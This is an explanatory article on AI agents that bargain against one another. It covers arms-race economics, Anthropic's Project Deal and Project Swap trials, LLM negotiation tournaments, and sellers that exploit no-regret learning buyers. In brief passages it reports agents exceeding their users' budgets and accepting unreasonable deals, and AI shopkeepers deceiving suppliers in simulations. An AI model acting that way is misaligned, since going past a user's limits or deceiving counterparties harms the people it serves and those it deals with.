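# Competition among learning agents: shared gains, exploitation and arms races

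## How to tell a shared gain from exploitation and an arms race

Learning agents, programs that adapt to experience, compete when they act for parties with conflicting interests. One shop's pricing software may compete with a rival's, or a shopper's assistant may haggle with a seller's. The subject draws on game theory, market economics and machine learning, and has become practical as companies hand buying, selling and pricing to AI systems.

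Researchers disagree about whether stronger agents will make everyone better off. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI agents could dramatically cut transaction costs, the time and money people spend on finding a counterparty, agreeing terms and enforcing them. People would then attempt trades that nobody now bothers with. They also warn that adoption can make sense for each user and still leave the market working badly. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) worry in *Virtual Agent Economies* that people with the most capable assistants will win better deals, and will do so more often than any human haggler could. They cite high-frequency trading as a precedent, and its speed race on stock exchanges is a real arms race. There is already some evidence of unequal deals in bargaining. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial market where AI models traded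 employees' belongings, people with the weaker model got worse deals and did not seem to notice.

### A trade worth 40

In economics, a game is any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The parties are called players, and a player's payoff is what it ends up with, in this case money. A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to the results of earlier play, whether by a fixed update rule, further training, or reasoning over a record of what happened. An LLM agent is a large language model given tools, instructions and a goal, and left to act over many steps.

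Suppose a seller can supply an item at a cost of 60 and a buyer values it at 100. The trade creates a surplus of 40, the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The price divides this surplus between them without changing its size. Two equally good bargaining agents would settle at 80, so each side would gain 20. Welfare is the sum of all parties' gains, minus what they spend on competing, and consumer welfare is the customers' part of it. With two basic agents, welfare is 40 and consumer welfare is 20.

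Now a vendor offers a better agent for 6 per trade. Against a basic agent it shifts the split to 30/10, so a seller who has it gets a price of 90 and a buyer who has it pays 70. Two better agents cancel out and the price returns to 80. After the fee, the payoffs are these, with the seller's first:

| | Buyer keeps the basic agent | Buyer upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Seller keeps the basic agent | 20, 20 | 10, 24 |
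| Seller upgrades | 24, 10 | 14, 14 |

If the buyer stays basic, the seller earns 24 by upgrading and 20 otherwise. If the buyer upgrades, the seller earns 14 by upgrading and 10 otherwise. The seller does better by upgrading in both cases, and the same is true for the buyer. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both upgrade and earn 14 each instead of the 20 they started with.

### Transfers, losses and arms races

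If the better agent were free and only the seller had it, 10 would move from buyer to seller and total welfare would stay at 40, which is a pure transfer. At a fee of 6, the buyer still loses 10 but the seller gains only 4. The other 6 is a loss to the extent that the fee pays for computing and engineering that could have served another purpose. Any part that is pure profit for the vendor is another transfer. Looking only at consumer welfare can hide the loss. When only the buyer upgrades, consumer welfare rises from 20 to 24 while total welfare falls from 40 to 34.

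Tullock (1971) argued in *The Cost of Transfers* that people who stand to gain or lose by a transfer will spend resources to get it or prevent it. He was objecting to economists who then tended to treat transfers as costless to society as a whole. His examples included bargaining, theft and war. Much of the spending is defensive. For example, a buyer who upgrades second spends 6 just to win back the 10 that the seller's upgrade took.

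An arms race is spending on capability that benefits each party alone but leaves all of them worse off when everyone does it. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) gives the general condition. Let *a* be what a party takes from the other side by hiring an agent when the other side has none, and let *x* be the agent's fee. A race starts whenever *a* is larger than *x*, and it costs the pair 2*x*. If an upgrade would take 10 from an opponent without one, nobody would buy it at a price of 11, and a price of 1 would start a race that wasted only 2. The waste is greatest when the price is just below the gain.

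Ashenfelter and colleagues studied police and fire department wage disputes in New Jersey between 1978 and 1995, in which an arbitrator had to pick either the union's final offer or the employer's. A lawyer on the union's side alone raised the arbitrators' preferred wage increase by about 2.1 percentage points, and a lawyer on the employer's side alone lowered it by about 2.5. Fees were about $5,000 for a union and up to $15,000 for an employer. A permanent one percent raise was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer, so hiring a lawyer was worthwhile for each side even in a unit of five to ten employees. Over the years lawyers became nearly universal, and results with two lawyers looked much like results with none. The parties chose whether to hire, so unseen differences between cases may account for part of the effect. The study also found signs that in the early years lawyers talked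 their clients out of unreasonable positions, which would mean that some of the spending on lawyers was useful.

An arms race can prevent beneficial trades as well as waste fees. *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race* (Glode, Green and Lowery, 2012) models firms that invest in valuing securities more accurately. Expertise gives one firm an edge in bargaining, but rivals' investments neutralise it, as when both sides in a divorce hire expensive lawyers. The paper's definition of an arms race also includes the risk that trade breaks down. When uncertainty jumps, a trader has reason to fear that an expert will accept only offers that are bad for the trader, and so may refuse to deal. If this fear prevented one in ten deals between the two upgraded agents, the average surplus would drop from 40 to 36 and each side would end with 12 instead of 14.

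### When better agents pay for themselves

So far the better agents have only changed the price. They may also create surplus, but the two upgrades cost 12 in total, so they raise welfare only if together they add more than 12 in surplus.

The most likely source of a shared gain is deals that would otherwise have failed. Suppose basic agents fail to agree in four negotiations out of ten, each of which could have created a surplus of 40. The average surplus is then 24, or 12 a side. If two better agents closed every deal, the average surplus would be 40, leaving 28 after fees, or 14 a side. The race above ended with the same payoffs, but here they are an improvement. With a combined fee of 12, the better agents produce a net gain only if they turn more than three in every ten negotiations from failures into deals.

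Larsen (2014), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, estimated that 17–24% of negotiating pairs in wholesale used-car auctions failed to trade even though both could have gained, losing 12–23% of the available gains. About 35% of negotiations broke down, according to VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations*, so about half or more of the failures were trades that could have benefited both sides. In theory, some of this loss is unavoidable when each side keeps its valuation private, but Larsen found that real bargaining fell short of even that limit. If the same share of gains were at stake in trades worth 40, flawless agents would recover between 4.8 and 9.2 per negotiation. That would cover two fees of 2 but not two fees of 6, and the software may well become that cheap because it costs little to copy.

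Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to search more widely than people do and to match buyers with products that suit them better, which would add to the surplus from rescued deals. They also describe harms to outsiders. An agent that writes a tailored job application for next to nothing helps the applicant who uses it, but when everyone uses one, employers receive so many applications that they find it harder to pick the right candidate. Any measure of welfare has to include the effect on those employers.

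### Measuring exploitation

A stronger agent exploits a weaker one when it gains at the weaker one's expense, compared with what each would get in a match between equals. The comparison matters because an exploited agent can still gain from a trade. A buyer who pays 90 for something worth 100 is 10 better off than with no trade, but 10 worse off than in an equal match, which would have brought a gain of 20.

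*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a related definition for the special case of private information, in which an agent exploits others if it uses what they cannot know to benefit itself while making their outcome, or the collective one, worse. Judging whether an outcome is worse requires a reference point. The accompanying bargaining experiment provides one through control matches in which the otherwise informed side lacks that advantage.

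One side's advantage should be measured against the result of a match between equals, which may not be an even split. New Jersey employers won 41% of cases when neither side had a lawyer and 45% when both did. They won 19% when only the union had one, and 71% when only the employer did. Compared with cases where neither side had a lawyer, a union's lawyer lowered an unrepresented employer's win rate by 22 points. Using an even split as the baseline would overstate the drop as 31 points, because something else about these disputes already favoured the unions.

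Comparing the two sides of a single match goes wrong for a similar reason, since selling may simply be the better position. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports simulated supply-chain bargaining between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, in both roles:

| | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells to GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 | $1,493 |
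| GPT-5-mini sells to GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 | $1,504 |

GPT-5.2, the stronger model, earned $369 more than GPT-5-mini when it was the seller but only $144 more when it was the buyer. Swapping the roles separates skill from position by showing how each model did in the same role, where GPT-5.2 earned about $250 to $260 more. The combined profit hardly changed, so changing which side had the stronger model almost entirely just moved profit between buyer and seller.

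Whether a weaker party appears to gain or lose can depend on which evenly matched pair is the baseline. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) uses a match between two strong agents and finds that buyers with weak agents pay roughly 2% more. A match between two weak agents can give a different answer. In the market where basic agents fail to close four deals in ten, a buyer with a basic agent averages 12 against another basic agent. If the seller upgrades to an agent that closes every deal at 85, the buyer gets 15. The buyer has gained from the seller's upgrade but still gets less than the 20 that each side would have received, before fees, if both had better agents. Capability is also relative. It means how well an agent pursues its goal against a given set of opponents, and a score against one set need not carry over to another.

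### Terms for play that repeats

Learning agents usually meet many times, and a few more terms help describe where their play ends up. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If both players upgrade, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because a player that switched back to the basic agent while the other did not would see its payoff drop from 14 to 10.

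The remaining terms need an example in which the agents have a few more options. Each day the seller's agent asks 70, 80 or 90 for the item, and the buyer's agent picks one of the same three prices as its limit, the most it will accept. If the asking price is at or below the limit, they trade at the asking price. Suppose the limit is 80 on odd days and 90 on even days.

Regret is how much more a player would have earned by always taking the action that was best in hindsight. A seller that always asks 70 earns 10 a day. Always asking 80 would have earned 20, so its regret is 10 a day. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret falls to zero as play goes on, whatever the other side does. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews the standard ways to build one. The best known, exponential weights, picks actions at random, with odds that grow exponentially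 with what each action would have earned so far. With *k* actions, payoffs between 0 and *h*, and *n* rounds, a suitably tuned version keeps its expected average regret below 2*h*√(ln *k* / *n*) if the learner can see after each round what every action would have earned. For the seller's three prices and a top profit of 30, that limit is about 6.3 a day after 100 days and 0.63 after 10,000.

Swap regret is a stricter measure. It is how much more a player would have earned by replacing each action, every time it was used, with whichever action would have earned the most in its place. If the seller asks 70 on odd days and 90 on even days, earning 10 and 30, it averages 20. No fixed price would have done better, so its regret is zero. But if it had asked 80 every time it asked 70, it would have averaged 25, so its swap regret is 5.

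These two measures correspond to two looser relatives of Nash equilibrium, which allow the players' actions to move together as if both took advice from a common source, in this trade the calendar. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which nobody would do better by ignoring the pattern and sticking to one fixed action. The 70-and-90 pattern qualifies, since the buyer also averages 20 and no fixed limit would have brought more. In a correlated equilibrium, nobody would gain by replacing any particular action either. The 70-and-90 pattern is not one, because the seller would gain by replacing its 70s. If they become 80s, the pattern is a correlated equilibrium, with the seller averaging 25 and the buyer 15. As Hartline explains, play in which neither side has regret amounts to a coarse correlated equilibrium, and play in which neither has swap regret amounts to a correlated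 one. Both results describe the whole record of play, so daily moves may cycle for ever, as the asking prices do here, while the proportions in the record stay fixed.

The last term is the Stackelberg value, which is what a player can earn by committing to a strategy first while the other best-responds. If the seller commits to asking 90, the buyer can either accept and gain 10 or refuse and gain nothing. The buyer accepts, and the seller earns its Stackelberg value of 30 by commitment alone, without a better agent and without paying 6. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) explains that this value is a natural benchmark for learning agents because, under mild conditions, a player facing a low-regret learner can secure nearly this much per round by repeating its committed strategy. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) recounts that some learners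 let an opponent take even more, whereas no-swap-regret learners limit the opponent to roughly the Stackelberg value.

### Four questions

Four questions can be put to any market in which learning agents compete.

1. Did the total gain rise? The count takes in everyone affected and subtracts what the parties spent on their agents. More deals, or higher profits for one side, do not settle it.
2. Who received it? Each party's payoff needs comparing with a match between equals, and the customers' share needs reporting separately from the firms'.
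3. Did an early lead grow? A seller that upgrades first earns 24 to the buyer's 10. If the buyer upgrades the next day, the lead is gone. If the extra money, or the data from extra trades, pays for a still better agent, the gap can widen with every round.
4. Did behaviour settle into anything predictable? It may come to rest at a Nash equilibrium, keep to steady proportions while the moves cycle, or do neither. An outcome can also be stable and poor: once both sides have upgraded and earn 14, neither has any reason to stop paying.

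## Unequal agents bargaining for people

Anthropic ran Project Deal for a week in December 2025 with 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee's answers became instructions for an agent with $100 to spend. The agents traded in a channel on Slack, an office messaging service, where a program called on them in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They haggled in ordinary language, and no human could step in or approve a deal.

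Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People handed over the goods their agents had sold in only one market, which was all-Opus. They learned which one it was after filling in a survey about all four. Agents in that market struck 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. Because chance alone decided who had the weaker agent, the two mixed markets tested what happens when agents are unequal.

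### What the stronger model was worth

People with Opus agents got better prices as both buyers and sellers. Anthropic compared prices for the same item across the four markets and found that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, while an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. Some gaps were much wider. The same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bike for $65 through Opus and for $38 through Haiku.

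These two effects almost cancel. If they simply add up, as the estimate assumes, two Haiku agents would settle on a price only 23 cents lower than two Opus agents would. The two upgrades cancelled out in a similar way in the trade worth 40.

Haiku agents paid Opus sellers an average of $24.18, while Opus agents paid them $18.63. The gap of $5.55 shrinks to $2.45 when the item is held constant, so much of it probably comes from differences in what the pairs were trading. Even $2.45 may be too high, because the deals were not assigned at random. Anthropic notes that the estimate would overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

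Opus users also completed about two more deals each, a large difference given that the 69 people in the real market averaged about 5.4 deals each, counting purchases and sales. These extra deals may not have made the market as a whole better off. If Opus agents found trades that Haiku agents would have missed, an all-Opus market should close more deals than a mixed one. The real market, which was all-Opus, closed 186 deals, while the three trial markets, two of them mixed, averaged about 199 (the four markets closed 782 in total). This evidence is thin, but it gives no reason to think that stronger agents enlarged the market. Some of the extra deals may have come from Opus agents reaching a buyer before a Haiku agent did. An item was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus seller, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

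The instructions people gave their agents mattered much less than which model the agents ran on. Some participants asked for a friendly agent because they would be dealing with colleagues, while others told theirs to start low and negotiate hard. Sellers who asked for aggression got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic allowed for that, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers paid no less, and aggressive sellers were not clearly more likely to sell. The agents could follow odd instructions, and one haggled throughout as a heartbroken cowboy. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which the way people prompted their agents did affect the results.

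Participants barely noticed the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents. Participants also ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales their agents had brought them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku one. With so few people, that split could easily be chance, and the sample was too small to detect a modest preference. A buyer who overpays by $2.45 for a second-hand item has little to compare the price with, so people may plausibly miss such losses, but the survey does not show that they would also miss larger ones.

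The stakes were small. An advantage of about $2.50 a deal, over five or six deals a person, adds up to roughly $14 for the week. The participants were volunteers who knew one another, and both models came from the same company. Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive, and it expects agents working for companies to face very different incentives. Participants did not pay for their agents, so there is no fee to subtract from the gains, although 46% said they would be willing to pay for such a service.

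### Agents that misjudge their own side

An agent that bargains well is of limited use if it pursues something its user doesn't want. One participant in Project Deal got a snowboard identical to the one they already owned. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) examined this problem in a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor, with the aim of getting everyone a summer read they would enjoy.

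Each participant also ranked ten books, so the researchers could check how well an agent knew its user's taste. Of the 45 possible pairs of books, agents put 61% in the same order as their users did, or about 27 pairs, where guessing would have got 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But if two agents each judge a swap to be an improvement, and each is right 61% of the time, independently of the other, the swap would suit both people only 37% of the time. Agents presumably do better when a user likes one book far more than another, but a market in which agents on both sides often misread their users will miss many of the best matches.

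The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented. This shortfall differs from the price gaps in Project Deal. When two people would each prefer the other's book, learning their tastes benefits both, whereas a tougher negotiator can at most get a better deal for its own side.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. Project Deal had only two mixed markets, so these repetitions make it less likely that its result was a fluke. However, the company was again testing its own models on its own staff.

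### A larger total and a smaller share

Simulated negotiations allow far more comparisons, and they show that the total gain and how it is divided change together. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models for *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. In games of up to ten agents, the models divided up items, bargained over a treaty or decided jointly how to spend a budget. The researchers measured each model's capability by its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

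More capable agents increased the joint gain and also took more from weaker ones. Both can happen in the same trade. Suppose two basic agents would share a surplus of 40 equally, and replacing one of them with a stronger agent raises the surplus to 48. If the stronger agent takes two thirds of that, the weaker one gets 16, which is 4 less than before. The weaker agent gains from the replacement only if it keeps more than 20 of the 48, or about 42%.

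Zhang and colleagues found that play turned from fair to exploitative within the range of current frontier models, so choosing one leading model over another may already make the difference between fair and exploitative play. Treaty bargaining stayed more stable than the other two games when the models differed in capability. Letting a model write more reasoning before it acted did not reliably improve results, so paying for longer reasoning is an uncertain way to win a negotiation, even where a better model would help.

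### Why the best bargainer also closed the most deals

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of 15,000 negotiations in which taking a larger share of each deal went with closing more deals, not fewer as one might expect. Five models released in 2025 each bought from and sold to every model, including a copy of itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 product listings. In 400 of these, the buyer's limit was at or above the seller's cost, so a deal could benefit both. In the other 200, the buyer's limit was below the seller's cost, so the right outcome was no deal.

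The seller named a price first, and the two sides then took turns for up to ten rounds. Neither could see the other's limit. Agents made binding offers through a command separate from their messages, so it was always clear what they had agreed to. All agents received the same bargaining advice, which included opening aggressively and making smaller concessions over time.

The table shows each model's share of the surplus, averaged over its five opponents. The columns headed "all" count a failed negotiation as zero.

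| | Buying, closed deals | Buying, all | Selling, closed deals | Selling, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

OpenAI's o3 took the largest share in both roles and had the highest deal rates, 98.0% as a buyer and 95.6% as a seller. Selling was usually the better position. When o3 bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 32.3% and the seller 67.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 11.6% when it bought from o3. Its user would have received about 21 percentage points more with o3 as the buyer.

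As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any other model, giving up 55% of its remaining margin each round. Economists call this price discrimination, which means trying to charge each buyer close to the most that buyer would pay.

Suppose an item costs the seller 60, and one buyer values it at 150 and another at 90. At a fixed price of 85, both buy, and the seller earns 25 from each, or 50 in total. At a fixed price of 145, only the first buys, so the seller earns 85 but loses a trade that would have created a surplus of 30. A seller that starts at 180 and comes down in steps may sell to the first buyer at 145 and to the second at 85, earning 110 in total. Starting high lets the seller look for the most the first buyer will pay, and the later concessions bring the price down to one the second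 buyer will accept.

High openings may also work because of anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later offers towards it. Psychologists have long observed this in people. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found it in language models negotiating the sale of a car. The final agreements followed the first proposed price much more closely than they followed what the two sides valued.

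Descending offers work only if the first buyer accepts 145 instead of waiting for 85. Backus and colleagues (2020), whom Bergemann and colleagues cite, studied more than 25 million eBay negotiations and found that more patient buyers got lower prices. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an impatient buyer. It had the shortest negotiations and gave up 67% of its remaining room per round, compared with 47% for o3. Despite these concessions, it had the lowest deal rate of any buyer, at 86.4%. It did worst on cheap items, keeping 17% of the surplus when its limit was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest, whereas o3 kept between 44% and 50% throughout.

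It is hard to tell which bargaining habit affected the results, because there were only five models and they differed in opening prices, concessions and general ability all at once. A cleaner test would change one model's opening price and keep everything else the same.

The choice of models affected the total surplus less than its division. On listings where a deal made sense, the buyer's deal rate ranged from 86.4% with Flash to 98.0% with o3, while its share of the surplus ranged from 11.6% in the worst pairing to 61.8% in the best. Still, o3 closed about 46 more deals than Flash per 400 such listings.

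Some of the deals that o3 closed destroyed value, because the seller sold below cost to a buyer who valued the item at even less than that cost. In the 200 listings where no gain was possible, o3 got the seller to accept a loss 5% of the time, or about ten times per opponent. No other buyer did so in more than 0.4% of cases. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations with o3 and Flash in 9.5%, while o3 never did so against itself. o3 probably still raised the total value compared with Flash, since it closed 46 extra good deals and only about ten bad ones. But counting closed deals alone would treat all 56 as improvements.

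These mistakes resemble the ones in *The Automated but Risky Game*, where agents exceeded their users' budgets and agreed to unreasonable deals. The user of a weak agent therefore risks more than a slightly worse price. Such failures were rare in the Bergemann tournament when a good deal was available; the failure rate was under 1% for every model. Its agents had instructions to calculate the result before each offer, which may have helped. Agents can also gain at others' expense by deceiving them, as AI shopkeepers in simulated markets have done to their suppliers.

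### The cost of holding out

Agents in the Bergemann tournament lost nothing by haggling longer, up to the limit of ten rounds. In practice, delay matters because goods lose value, production waits and people have other things to do. The supply-chain simulations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* included losses from delay. Stronger models bargained longer in these simulations, which reduced the surplus they were bargaining over.

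Holding out can therefore become an arms race in which the parties lose time instead of paying fees. Suppose two agents share 40 equally if they settle at once, and each round of delay reduces the total by 2. If one agent holds out and the other gives in after a round, 38 is left, and the one that held out might get 26 and the other 12. If both hold out for five rounds, 30 is left and each gets 15 instead of 20.

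| | Buyer settles quickly | Buyer holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Seller settles quickly | 20, 20 | 12, 26 |
| Seller holds out | 26, 12 | 15, 15 |

Holding out is better for each side whatever the other does, so both hold out and get 15 when they could have had 20. Nobody pays this loss to a vendor, so a tally of what people spend on their agents would not include it.

Some delay is useful, however. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the standard theory of alternating offers, two players who know everything about each other agree immediately. When their limits are private, they need a few rounds to find out whether a deal is possible, and an agent that gives up early can lose the whole surplus. As buyers in the tournament, o3 took 6.5 rounds on average and Flash took 5.7. If all deals are treated as equally valuable, the difference in their deal rates means that an extra round would have to destroy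 about 15% of the surplus before o3's longer haggling left buyer and seller worse off together. A round of messages destroys far less than that when the goods are second-hand furniture, but it might destroy more for fresh food or idle factory capacity, especially if each round took a day.

### Bargaining skill and general capability

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that LMArena ratings, which measure how much people like a model's answers to all sorts of questions, predicted bargaining results. But bargaining may depend on narrower skills that higher-rated models merely tend to have. Two sets of experiments suggest that it does. In one, large models failed to use what they understood, and in the other, training made a much smaller model excellent at bargaining.

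Cosentino and colleagues had agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery time, warranty and colour. Each side had its own private priorities. Negotiating several terms at once can benefit both sides. For example, a buyer in a hurry may pay more for quick delivery that costs the seller little. In some trials, the researchers gave one or both sides a ranked list of the other's priorities. They mainly used Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model with 235 billion parameters (a rough measure of size), and repeated the experiments with the larger DeepSeek-R1.

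The informed agents understood the lists and, in their written reasoning, identified the other side's priorities early and correctly. Yet when only the seller had this information, the buyer's result improved and the seller's got worse. To find out why, the researchers checked whether each new offer moved towards what the other side wanted and whether it also improved the terms that mattered most to the agent making it. Agents often conceded without getting anything important in return. Requiring them to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer made individual turns look more strategic but did not make the final agreements more efficient.

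This is the reverse of what one would expect from exploitation, since agents with an advantage in information gave some of that advantage away. The combined score rose slightly, from 1.096 with no information to 1.148 when both sides had it, on a scale where each side scores 0 at its walk-away point and 1 at its ideal contract. This gain of almost 5% came from openness between two parties and may not carry over to disclosure rules for a whole market. Cosentino and colleagues cite earlier work by Deng and colleagues (2024) in which models did exploit private information when price was the only issue. Using an advantage seems to be harder when it requires trading one term against another over many turns.

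Training can teach a model to use its bargaining position. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only as a buyer. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score was the share of the surplus that the buyer kept. With a budget of 100 and a seller's cost of 60, buying at 70 scores 0.75 and buying at 100 scores 0. Walking away also scores 0, and offering more than the budget scores −1. If the seller's cost is above the budget, the buyer can do no better than walk away.

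The untrained model tended to open with an offer close to its whole budget, which gave away nearly everything. In the first 12 rounds of training it learned to open much lower. Between rounds 12 and 20 it went too low, and many negotiations ended in deadlock because it could not defend its offers well. With further training it learned when to concede and how to argue for its price, and its share of the surplus recovered. The finished agent captured more surplus than frontier models more than ten times its size. It also still did well against stronger sellers that it had not met in training and against openly hostile ones.

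Bergemann and colleagues had less success when they trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate recorded negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then raised the deal rate again but reversed part of the gain in surplus share. The researchers attribute the problem to their scoring, which did not distinguish a sensible decision to walk away from a bad decision to accept. Liu and colleagues' scoring does distinguish the two, which may explain part of the difference in results, although their model was also larger and faced a different opponent.

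A person who picks a bargaining agent by its general reputation may therefore choose the wrong one. A small specialist model can beat a famous model at haggling over a price and still be useless at finding out what its user wants. That was the main weakness in Project Swap. Small models are also cheap to run, which makes an arms race more likely but limits the money wasted on fees.

The result of such a race is harder to predict from these experiments. Liu and colleagues kept the seller's model fixed to see how the buyer adapted, and they prevented it from ever selling below cost. In a real market the sellers would train too. Two agents that had both learned to open aggressively might find prices that suit both sides, or they might get stuck in the kind of deadlock the buyer went through when it trained alone. A buyer that knew how the seller learned could also bargain in a way that changes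 the seller's later behavior.

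## Steering a rival that learns

An agent that can predict how its opponent learns can win without being better at the game, by giving the opponent experiences that lead it into bad moves later. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) worked out how much a seller could earn this way. The question was practical because an earlier study had found that most advertisers' bids on Microsoft's Bing were consistent with no-regret learning. Search engines rarely disclose how they set minimum prices, so even an advertiser with no rival for a keyword may face a price that responds to its own past bids.

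### A buyer that keeps overpaying

The seller targets mean-based learners, which keep a running total of what each action would have earned so far and almost never pick one that is far behind. Over *T* rounds, a learner is γ-mean-based if it picks an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total trails another's by more than γ*T*. It is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as *T* grows. With 1,000 rounds and a γ of 0.02, if an action's total is more than 20 behind, the learner picks it with probability at most 2%. Exponential weights and many other common no-regret learners are mean-based.

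Suppose such a buyer values an item at 1. The seller gives it away for 50 rounds and then charges 2 for another 50. After the free rounds, buying has a total payoff of 50 and not buying has 0. Each purchase at 2 then loses the buyer 1, but the total for buying stays above zero until round 100, so the buyer keeps buying. The buyer ends with no gain, and the seller has collected 100, an average of 1 per round.

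At round 51, the buyer has no way of knowing whether the high price is the new norm or an anomaly, as Braverman and colleagues point out. Stopping after the free rounds would have earned it 50, but it still has no regret, because regret compares its result only with fixed actions. It earned 0 by always buying, and never buying would also have earned 0. A guarantee of no regret therefore does not protect a learner from exploitation. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) makes the same point about a game discussed below, in which an opponent exploits a mean-based learner that need not have any significant regret.

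### Charging each buyer its full value

In this example, the seller could have earned just as much by charging 1 in every round. The trick becomes valuable when the seller cannot see what a buyer is willing to pay. Suppose one buyer values the item at 1 and another at 2, and each is equally likely to turn up each round. A price of 1 always sells and a price of 2 sells half the time, so either price earns an average of 1 per round. A single offer that is free for the first half of the rounds and costs 2 after that also averages only 1, because both buyers accept it throughout.

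Braverman and colleagues proved that a chain of such offers can earn almost 1.5, the average value of the item. Consider an example with 1,000 rounds that, for simplicity, counts each buyer's totals as if it were present in every round. Offer A is free for 50 rounds and then costs 2. The low-value buyer gains 50, loses it by round 100, and is then ready to switch. The seller now opens offer B, which is free for 45 rounds and then costs 2. When the buyer's gain from B is gone, at round 190, the seller opens offer C, and so on. The low-value buyer pays 2 about half the time, for an average of about 1 per round, which is its full value for the item.

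The high-value buyer gains 100 from the free rounds of offer A and breaks even on every later purchase, so its total for A stays at 100. Its total for offer B never exceeds 90, so it never switches. It pays a price of 2 in 950 of the 1,000 rounds. The seller earns about 1.45 per round on average, and shorter free periods would bring this closer to 1.5.

Compared with a fixed price of 1, this only shifts gains from the buyer to the seller, since the buyer gets the item in every round either way. Compared with a fixed price of 2, exploitation makes the market more efficient, raising the total gain from 1 to 1.5 per round because the low-value buyer now gets the item as well. But the seller takes nearly all of that total, leaving buyers with almost nothing.

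The result depends on the low-value buyer being willing to consider an offer that costs more than the item is worth to it. In ordinary first-price and second-price auctions, bidding above one's value never pays, and a buyer can rule it out from the start. The seller can still profit from such a buyer by lowering its minimum price over time, but it can no longer take everything. Braverman and colleagues work through an example in which the buyer's value is 0.25 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time:

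| How the seller sells | Revenue per round |
|---|---|
| Best fixed price | 0.25 |
| Minimum price falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after a third of the rounds; buyer never overbids | 0.29 |
| One offer, free for half the rounds and then 1 | 0.33 |
| Chain of offers | almost 0.50 |

With the falling minimum, a buyer with a value of 1 keeps bidding 0.5 long after 0.25 would have been enough. Bidding 0.5 builds up a lead in total profit during the first third of the rounds, and bidding 0.25 only makes up that lead in the last round.

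The chain works for any distribution of values, but only with one buyer at a time. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) presents an auction that takes the full value from several competing mean-based buyers.

### Bidders that resist

If the high-value buyer had copied the low-value one, it would have got the item free about half the time and gained about 1 per round instead of 0.1. Braverman and colleagues built a learner that can do this. It runs a separate copy of a no-regret learner for each possible value, and each copy has extra actions that let it behave as the buyer would at a lower value. Against this buyer, the seller's best strategy is to charge the best fixed price in every round.

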